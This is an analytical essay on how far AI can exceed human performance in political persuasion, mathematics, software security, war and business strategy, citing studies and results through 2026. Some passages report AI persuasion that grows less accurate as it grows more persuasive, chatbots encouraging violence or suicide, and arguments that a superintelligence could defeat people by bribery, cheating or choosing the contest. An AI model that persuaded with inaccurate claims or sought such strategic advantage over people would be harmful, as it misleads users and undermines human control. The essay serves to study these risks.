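Conversation with an AI was considerably more persuasive than a single message in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 52% more. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

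The larger study also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive in conversation:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but trained differently | 3.5 points |
| Choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just asking it to persuade | 2.3 points |
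| Using personal information about the listener | 0.4 points |

If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, gaining five points would take about 1,400 times as much. Better training and instructions take much less computing power. A model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o by choosing among at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

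Changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiment with expert persuaders, whether listeners thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

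The estimate of 15.9 points covers only the methods that the researchers tried, so it is not a ceiling. The same combination would produce a shift of 26.5 points in people who initially disagreed. The AIs in the 2026 experiment achieved 13 to 14 points, but this does not establish a plateau, because that experiment covered different issues and the researchers did not train its models specifically to persuade.

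The limits on persuasion that researchers have found so far come mainly from the method used. A persuader who sends a single message cannot respond to objections, and a slow writer can make only a few points. Some theories of communication suggest that listeners may also have a psychological limit, but researchers have not located it in these experiments. The evidence for such a limit would be stronger if quite different methods of persuasion all reached the same maximum effect.

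The effect of a single conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead was still statistically significant, but it had shrunk to 1.5 points. Repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, or they might make people wary, as the quiz did. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying this from 770 Italian adults who each discussed one topic with an AI in four weekly sessions.

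### From opinions to actions

People can agree with an argument without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether British adults would sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

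The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mostly got people to act on views they already held.

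In the final experiment with expert persuaders, AI competed against canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had an unrelated conversation, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

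### Acting against one's own interest

These experiments are strong evidence that trained people are not close to the ceiling of text-based persuasion in general. They do not settle the narrower prediction about self-interest, because signing a petition requires almost no sacrifice and someone who gives 20 pence to charity may be glad to have done so.

The quiz experiment comes closer, because quiz takers lost money when they followed bad advice, and Claude misled them more often than people did. But the persuaders had no special training, and the quiz takers did not know they were acting against their own interest. Fraud usually works the same way, since victims think they are getting a good deal. Persuading people to do something they know will harm them is probably much harder, and the prediction does not distinguish between the two cases.

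Fraudsters already persuade people to act against their own interests. People reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2024, although some of those crimes, such as data theft, involve little persuasion. The total does not show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a trained fraudster.

AI could also make fraud more common without being more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the experiments with expert persuaders, note that a shortage of human workers has limited scams and that AI could help remove this limit. More fraud for this reason would not count against the prediction, which is about how persuasive AI is compared with trained people.

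Companion chatbots can build a relationship over months, which the experiments with strangers did not test. In 2021, a British man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his chatbot encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. American families have sued a chatbot company over the suicides of teenagers. These cases show that the possible harm is serious, but not how often chatbots cause it or whether a trained person would have had more influence.

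Researchers have run more trials of health chatbots, but these encourage people to do things that are good for them. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* cites a 2026 review of 43 studies in which 82% of comparisons favoured the chatbot, but only about a third showed a moderate or larger effect. Few studies followed people for more than a few months.

The prediction also allows the humans to work in teams and use simple tools. In the experiments with expert persuaders, people worked alone, could not paste in prepared text and could not type while waiting for a reply. Since the AI's advantage came mainly from volume, a searchable collection of prepared arguments might close some of the gap. The prediction as worded is still open, but the reason behind it, that trained people are already near the limit, looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

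### Unpredictable individuals and predictable averages

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may also put a ceiling on persuasion. Manipulating people is easier if one can predict how they will respond. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, so differences too small to measure may affect what a person does. If so, even a superintelligence could not always predict someone's response, which would make precise, long-term control over that person harder. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much chaos in the brain affects behaviour.

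Small uncertainties add up when a plan depends on one person making several decisions. Suppose a manipulator needs five particular decisions from an official and has an 80% chance of getting each one. If the chances are independent, the manipulator will get all five only about 33% of the time.

But someone who wants to influence a large population needs to predict only the average response. Suppose a message persuades one person in ten, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Among a million people, it will persuade about 100,000, and the actual number will rarely differ from that by more than 600. The persuader can estimate the average by testing the message on a sample, without understanding anyone's brain. This estimate assumes that people respond independently, but a scandal or a war could change everyone's response at once. As Heninger and Johnson point out, the statistics of some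 chaotic systems are also unpredictable.

Persuading someone in conversation also requires less foresight than forecasting the weather far ahead. The persuader can see each reply and adjust, so it needs to predict only the next few steps. Unpredictability therefore limits changing someone's mind in 15 minutes less than it limits controlling their behaviour for years.

Even a reliable average effect matters only if the persuader can reach enough people. Suppose an AI talks to 5% of voters and gets 2% of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Then one voter in 1,000 has switched, which changes the margin by 0.2 percentage points. If the AI reached half of all voters, the margin would change by two points, enough to decide many close elections. But few people outside a paid study may want to spend 14 minutes discussing politics with a machine, and the other candidate could use the same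 AI.

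## Mathematics and algorithm design

Research as a whole has no performance ceiling, even though a single problem may have a best possible answer. A mathematician who settles one question can move on to another, and the answer often raises new questions. Greater intelligence could therefore still be worth a lot even if people were close to the best answer on many problems, unless useful problems ran out.

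People usually cannot tell how close they are to the best answer to an open problem without solving it. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so their earlier results on those problems can be compared with the solutions.

### The lowest exponent for multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to draw graphics or run neural networks. The standard method for two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in total. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can cut larger matrices into four blocks, treat each block as a single number, and repeat the trick inside every block. The number of multiplications is then

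7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.81.

For n = 1,024, this means 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

With the best possible method, the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω for large n, where ω is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that ω can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries, and that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, point out that every improvement in the upper bound on ω in the 40 years before autumn 2026 relied on the laser method.

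| Date | ω is at most | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | Standard method |
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen |
| 2023 | 2.371866 | People, with the laser method |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | People, with the laser method |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | People, with the laser method |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | People and an AI system, with the laser method |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | An OpenAI model |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | An OpenAI model |

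The laser method was yielding smaller gains for more effort. For the August 2026 record, Dupont and colleagues raised the number of adjustable quantities in the calculation from about 25,000 to 7 million and used AlphaEvolve, an AI system, to refine their search. This lowered the exponent by 0.00016. Within two months, OpenAI's model lowered it by about 750 times as much.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that any method needs some constant multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n². The proof assumes that a method beats 9/4 and uses it to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The compressed network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method can exist. OpenAI also wrote a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer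 check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed two separate checkers.

Before they had help from AI, people had lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.3713, 84% of the way to 2.25. If the true exponent had been 2, this would have been only 63% of the way. People were closer to the ceiling than many experts believed, but not as close as the slow progress of the record suggested.

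### How the faster method works

OpenAI's method starts from polynomials, such as 2 + 3x + x². The school method for multiplying two polynomials with ten terms each takes 100 multiplications. The product has only 19 terms, so its values at 19 points determine it, and 19 multiplications are enough, not counting multiplication by fixed numbers.

The model found a way to squeeze extra products out of such calculations. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, generalised it to obtain c + 2 products from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. By repeating this in many variables, he can get as close as he likes to an exponent of

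(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c).

Roughly, the lower logarithm reflects the gain from the extra products, and the upper one reflects the extra work from the longer polynomials. With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, slightly better than the laser method. With c = 100 it gives 2.261, and as c grows it tends to 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the result from complex numbers to every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It also showed that no combination of the same ingredients could give a lower exponent. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presented another version. All three papers appeared within a month of OpenAI's. Mathematicians could follow and extend the argument quickly, so they had lacked only the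 idea. Similarly, Go professionals improved after AlphaGo showed them new moves.

### What a lower exponent is worth

The table gives n^ω for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns.

| Exponent | n^ω for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 | 170 billion |
| 2.37 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | 1 billion |
| 2 | 100 million |

The step from 2.37 to 2.25 saves a factor of three. An exponent of 2 would have saved a factor of thirty.

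Neither factor predicts real computing time, because the exponent describes only how the work grows with n. The number of operations is n^ω times a constant that differs between methods. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Suppose an old method takes n^2.37 operations and a new one takes 1,000 × n^2.25. The new one is faster only if n^0.12 is more than 1,000, which means n must exceed 10²⁵. A matrix of that size would have about as many entries as the Earth has atoms. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

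At practical sizes the ceiling is still unknown, and nobody has proved how many multiplications even 3-by-3 matrices need. OpenAI's proof also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, so 4-by-4 matrices need at least 12. Strassen's method, applied twice, uses 49. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48, the first improvement on 49 that works for complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes its developers tested and improved on it for 14.

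### Other results that people had missed

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. A cleverly scaled grid gives

n^(1 + C / log log n),

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^1.014 pairs. An upper bound of about n^(4/3), from 1984, still stands, so the ceiling lies somewhere between these exponents.

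The gain is negligible in practice. If C were 1, n^1.014 would overtake the old formula only once n had more than 10³⁰ digits. But the proof refuted a conjecture that almost everyone had believed. The combinatorialist Noga Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in the field had considered the problem. The proof used tools well known in algebraic number theory that few people had expected to matter for points on a plane.

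The Jacobian conjecture held that if a function built from polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere, so two different inputs never give the same output. In July 2026, mathematicians working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample with three variables. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample by computer on the day it was announced.

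A person can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by hand, but a blind search would have been very unlikely to find it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), Terence Tao counted 1,299 coefficients that all had to cancel, while the function's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each). The conjecture is still open for two variables.

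FrontierMath Tier 4, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of research-level problems with known answers. The best AI score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model had solved the last problem on which every AI had failed. A test like this has a ceiling of 100% because its answers are already known, but mathematics has no such limit. Epoch AI has since built a test from problems that nobody had solved.

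### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers also have to decide which questions to ask and which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models choose experiments on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. A person or a model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, and the same coding program ran them all. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts worked without AI help, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

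Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, a model with that advantage would need about 17. Claude Opus 5.5's attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much.

These experts were clearly below the ceiling, but Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose best achievable score was far above expert performance, so their results can't show how common such problems are. The figure of 2.3 also measures how quickly the model matched the experts, not how far it surpassed them. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

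Models look weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. The test also scores agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgement would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

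### Whether mathematics is a special case

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. Without such a check, mistakes get through more easily. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of them formally checked, after someone found a sign error.

Strength in mathematics does not automatically carry over to other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In a test described in EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026), however, Opus 5.5 had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, and it outperformed the experts' versions on 86 of 100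 tasks. Hidden tests scored these programs, and Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback. The evidence outside mathematics therefore comes mostly from work that is easy to check, which includes finding software flaws.

This objection is about how fast AI can improve and gives no reason to think that people are closer to the ceiling in other fields. In medicine and law, where feedback is slow, simple formulas have often beaten experts. People in such fields may have more room to improve than mathematicians, but that room is harder to measure.

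### Whether easy discoveries will run out

If people have already made the easiest discoveries, each new one should take more effort. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips kept improving because the industry hired those researchers. If AI makes research much cheaper, it could offset the growing difficulty of discovery for some time.

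The history of ω shows that diminishing returns can be limited to one method. After 2023, each new record with the laser method gained less than the one before, until a different idea brought a much larger gain. The November proof then ended progress on lowering ω, since the exponent can go no lower.

OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics gives a rough idea of how many results were within its model's reach. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 research questions and that the collection now holds 730 manuscripts in 375 groups. If each group answers one question, about 9% of the questions led to a result in the collection. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not finished papers. The selected results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, which suggests that many of the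 problems had received little attention and did not need years of work.

One would also expect a burst of results when a new tool first reaches a backlog of open problems, and the pace could fall once the tool has solved what it can. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. The rate at which AI solves these will be better evidence than the first wave of results. Open problems will not run out, but the remaining ones may be harder or less important.

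### Waiting for experiments

In laboratory science, thinking is often a small part of the work. If a ten-year project consists of two years of thinking and eight of experiments, a researcher who thought infinitely fast would still need eight years, a speedup of only 1.25 times.

A better researcher might also need fewer experiments. With TasteVal's factor of 2.3, the eight years would shrink to about three and a half. That factor comes from computer experiments lasting hours, and nobody has shown that it applies to medicine or chemistry. The scenario *AI 2027* makes a related assumption about AI research. In a passage quoted in *TastyBench*, *AI 2027* argues that hardware and waiting time would soon limit progress unless experiments were chosen better.

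Running more experiments at once has limited benefits. Jaffe and Sherburn note that extra machines allow more experiments in each round, while extra time allows more rounds, in which a researcher can learn from earlier results. Some experiments also have a fixed length, such as a trial that compares five-year survival rates.

These delays matter less when a calculation can replace a trial. Chemists can screen possible drugs and materials by computer before making any. *TasteBench* describes food research as lacking such shortcuts, so developers of plant-based meat have to pay panels to taste each version. It provides more than 21,000 ratings from such panels, covering 215 foods, to train programs that predict how a food will taste. A good enough program would remove much of the waiting, but people first had to taste the foods to supply the training data.

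## Cyber security, war and business: contests without fixed rules

In tic-tac-toe, a competent player can draw with any opponent who keeps to the rules, but an opponent determined to win could bribe the referee. The main reply to the ceiling argument is that players outside board games can often choose the contest, so being near the ceiling in some tasks doesn't protect people against an opponent who switches to others.

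### Choosing the contest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless its development stops, made this reply in *Rich domain*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. *Rich domain* calls a domain "rich" relative to people if they can't search through all its best strategies and can't easily prove that a given goal is out of reach. It puts tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as pure logic at the low end of the scale, tic-tac-toe in the real world higher up, and the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole at the high end. Real tic-tac-toe counts as richer than purely logical Go because real players have bodies, money and nerves.

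Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives the example of chess, where someone playing across a real table could annoy the opponent, offer a bribe, move a piece while nobody is looking, or find another way to get whatever the win was supposed to bring. Yudkowsky judges, without a calculation, that there is at least a one-in-three chance that people could not foresee all of a superintelligence's strategies, unless the system's options were as limited as those of a program that only reports whether mathematical statements are provable.

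In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky adds that an opponent may use laws of nature that others do not know. A medieval engineer who saw the complete design of an air conditioner would not understand why cold air came out of it.

The advantage of choosing the contest depends on how the tasks combine. If an opponent has ten independent routes to a goal and a 10% chance on each, at least one will succeed 65% of the time. But if the goal requires ten steps in a row and each has a 90% chance, the plan succeeds 35% of the time. A low ceiling on one task therefore protects people only if every route to the opponent's goal requires that task. For example, if every new drug needs a five-year trial, a company can't avoid the wait by picking a different drug.

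*The Problem*, from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level. In board games and in predicting protein structures, AI far surpassed the best people after little or no time at their level. These examples are a biased sample, since AI has so far only matched the best forecasters. But an opponent who can choose the contest will prefer the tasks with the most room to improve on human performance, so the biased sample may be the relevant one.

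The neuroscientist Erik Hoel disagrees in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, arguing that many problems have no solution vastly more efficient than the ones people already use, and that luck or a small asymmetry lets an ordinary person beat a superintelligence at all sorts of tasks. Handicap games support him only in part. Two extra stones and plenty of time were enough for the best human Go player to win, but most grandmasters lose to the chess engine Leela at blitz even with an extra rook.

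### What a small advantage is worth against a rival

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous American writer Gwern Branwen answers a related argument, that many problems become steeply harder as they grow, so a much more intelligent machine might solve only slightly larger ones and gain little. Gwern says the steep difficulty usually applies to perfect solutions to the worst cases, which few people need. By 2007, a program had found a round trip through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. People also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot can manage well even if it navigates worse than a worker.

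He also argues that small differences in performance can have large consequences, especially in competition. A racehorse can win by a fraction of a second, and a delivery firm with slightly better routes can overtake its rivals. Suppose a firm spends 97 cents to earn each dollar. If better planning cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises from 3 cents to almost 4 cents, an increase of about a third.

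Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 with a 2016 engine's 3,358. The Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of 94%, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. He treats the expected score as the chance of winning each game, which ignores draws, but his conclusion still holds if Carlsen's 6% came entirely from draws. The engine would then never lose a match, and it would fail to win only if all five games were drawn, about once in 40,000 matches.

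Competition also limits what such advantages are worth. As Grace noted, if the lawyers on both sides improve, neither side may gain anything. She also imagines customers soon becoming more resistant to much better advertisements, and corporate strategies going through a few rounds of attack and defence before settling into a new balance. In business, customers can still benefit when competing firms all improve. If every delivery firm cuts its costs by 1%, competition will push prices down and customers will get most of the saving.

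### Software flaws that people had missed

Computer security offers unusually good evidence of room for improvement, because a flaw found today in old code was there all along. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the official numbering bodies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. According to the security company VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

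Security professionals did not expect so many reported software flaws in 2026. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security teams, raised its median forecast from 59,427 in February to about 66,000 in June. FIRST attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, and saw no broad decline in software quality. Part of the increase is administrative, because more organisations can now issue the official CVE numbers (Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws).

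Even with that correction, human reviewers had clearly missed many flaws. The counts do not show how many remain, but comparing two independent searches of the same program gives an estimate. If each search finds 100 flaws and 50 appear on both lists, then each caught about half of the flaws, which suggests a total of about 200. If only five appear on both lists, the estimate is 2,000. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, as two similar AI models probably would.

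People have fixed software flaws more slowly than AI has helped to find them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found. The list marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of these had a recorded fix.

Most flaws never cause any harm. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, a share that has remained stable. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from the security group Cisco Talos showing that Microsoft announced 2,390 flaws in September and October, only four of which attackers had exploited at the time.

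However, a stable share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. Other counts also show increases, but of different sizes. Talos found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%, which would mean that the share exploited fell by a third. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google attributed the increase mainly to faster attacks on flaws that companies had already disclosed and fixed, so many victims could have protected themselves by updating their software.

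Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about attacks in general. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This suggests that many organisations have weaker defences than people already know how to build. It is weaker evidence about future attackers, and it covers only the attacks the centre had noticed.

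### Whether a perfect program protects the defender

A program has a finite number of flaws. If a defender repairs them all, an attacker who can only send input to the program cannot break it, however intelligent the attacker is, just as nobody can beat a perfect tic-tac-toe player. The ceiling favours the defender in this narrow contest. Talos expects the surge in discoveries of flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code, although programmers and AI systems keep writing new code with new flaws.

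A mathematical proof can show that a program does exactly what its specification requires, whereas testing can't show that it has no flaws. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took some 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took about 20 person-years. A modern operating system has tens of millions of lines, so verifying one this way by hand would be impractical. Barak and Edelman suggest in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that people with AI assistance could greatly expand the range of verified systems. AI's recent successes in writing computer-checked mathematics make this more plausible than it was when their essay appeared in 2022.

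A proof that a program is correct depends on its assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and a specification can itself omit something important. Attackers can also bypass the program. Gwern notes that the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed how rarely the US National Security Agency needed to defeat encryption mathematically, since it could often get the same information through legal orders or from equipment and people outside the encrypted system. A perfect program would therefore close only one route of attack, though this is still worth a lot if the remaining routes are slower, more expensive or easier to notice.

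### Numbers against quality in war

In war, a more intelligent side may have fewer soldiers or machines. In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much quality it takes to make up for numbers. Suppose forces of A and B units fire at each other, and each unit destroys enemy units at a constant rate, a for the first side and b for the second. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

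It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. If this difference is positive, the second side runs out of units first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, and a force outnumbered three to one needs more than nine times the quality per unit to win. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

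Quality here includes protection as well as firepower. If two sides start with units of equal quality, one side can reach the required ratio of nine by tripling its units' hit rate and cutting the enemy units' hit rate to a third.

A smaller force can do much better if it controls when and where to fight. If the enemy arrives in three equal parts, one after another, the smaller force loses less in each battle, and the overall quality it needs is a third of what it would need against the whole enemy at once.

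| Enemy units for each of one's own | Quality needed against the whole force | Quality needed if the enemy arrives in three parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 33 |

So a commander who could divide the enemy in this way would gain as much as one who made every soldier three times as effective. The law also suggests that an intelligent side should build more weapons, because doubling the number of drones is worth as much as quadrupling the quality of each.

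Lanchester's law assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit, that losses do not change how well the survivors fight, and that nobody retreats, hides or runs out of ammunition. If soldiers fight one-on-one, or fire into an area without seeing their targets, numbers and quality count equally, so a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the quality to match its enemy.

The historical evidence is mixed. In 1954, J. H. Engel showed that the square law fitted American losses in the battle of Iwo Jima well, but he lacked the daily Japanese figures needed to test it fully. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) used daily data from both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, and found that none of the basic versions fitted well. The law illustrates why a modest advantage in skill may not overcome a large one in numbers. But it can't be used to predict how a war between people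 and a more intelligent opponent would go, because such an opponent would try to avoid the kind of battle the law describes.

### Tests in air combat and war games

In August 2020, the American military research agency DARPA held a contest of simulated dogfights. A program from Heron Systems beat seven other teams' programs, then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. Five straight wins are fairly weak evidence of how large its advantage was, since they are compatible with a true chance of winning each fight as low as about 55%. The simulation also gave the program exact information about the other aircraft's position, which a real pilot would not have. The program often won with head-on gun attacks that air force safety rules forbid in training.

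DARPA announced in 2024 that AI had since flown a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. The safety pilots on board did not have to take over, but DARPA did not say who won. These tests show that AI can fly in close combat, and the simulated fights suggest that it can do so better than a skilled person under favourable conditions. Both are weak evidence about air war as a whole, in which pilots usually fire missiles from far away and the result also depends on radar, fuel, bases and the number of aircraft.

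Computer games offer larger samples but have fixed rules. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in StarCraft II, a game in which players build an economy and an army without seeing most of what their opponent does. DeepMind limited how quickly AlphaStar could act, so speed alone does not explain the result. But players cannot find an ally, negotiate or attack an opponent's electricity supply.

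War games about political crises more closely resemble the decisions governments make, but there is no agreed way to score the players. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. Neither study measured whether the models' choices led to better results, so neither shows how much people could improve at strategy. Both used models that are now several generations old.

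### Long-range planning in business and politics

Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence helps least with strategy. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from long-term ones, such as leading a company for ten years. Others can judge a bridge design before anyone builds it, but they can't judge a ten-year strategy until someone has tried it. The world is also noisy and other people react, so sophisticated methods, as in weather forecasting, predict no better than simple rules of thumb far enough ahead. They conclude that an AI would have a much greater advantage over people as an engineer than as a chief executive.

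The advantage might peak at a medium range. Suppose, for example, that a plan works only if every step goes as predicted, and a person predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and an AI 95%.

| Steps in the plan | Person succeeds | AI succeeds | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 25 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 7 |
| 100 | Almost never | 0.6% | 0.6 |

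Barak and Edelman also think that critics of AI make the wrong comparison. An AI with long-term goals would compete against a person with AI engineers and advisers that pursue only short-term goals, rather than against an unaided person. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI staff. Since both have equally good engineers, the AI firm's only advantage is whatever its chief executive adds.

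One reply is that long-term success does not require long-term prediction. A chief executive can look at the results of each step and revise the plan, so the AI in the example could use its five-point lead at every step, even if nobody could foresee the hundredth step. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay similarly argued that a capable planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. Controlling a process is also sometimes easier than forecasting it. Gwern quotes an aphorism that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control."

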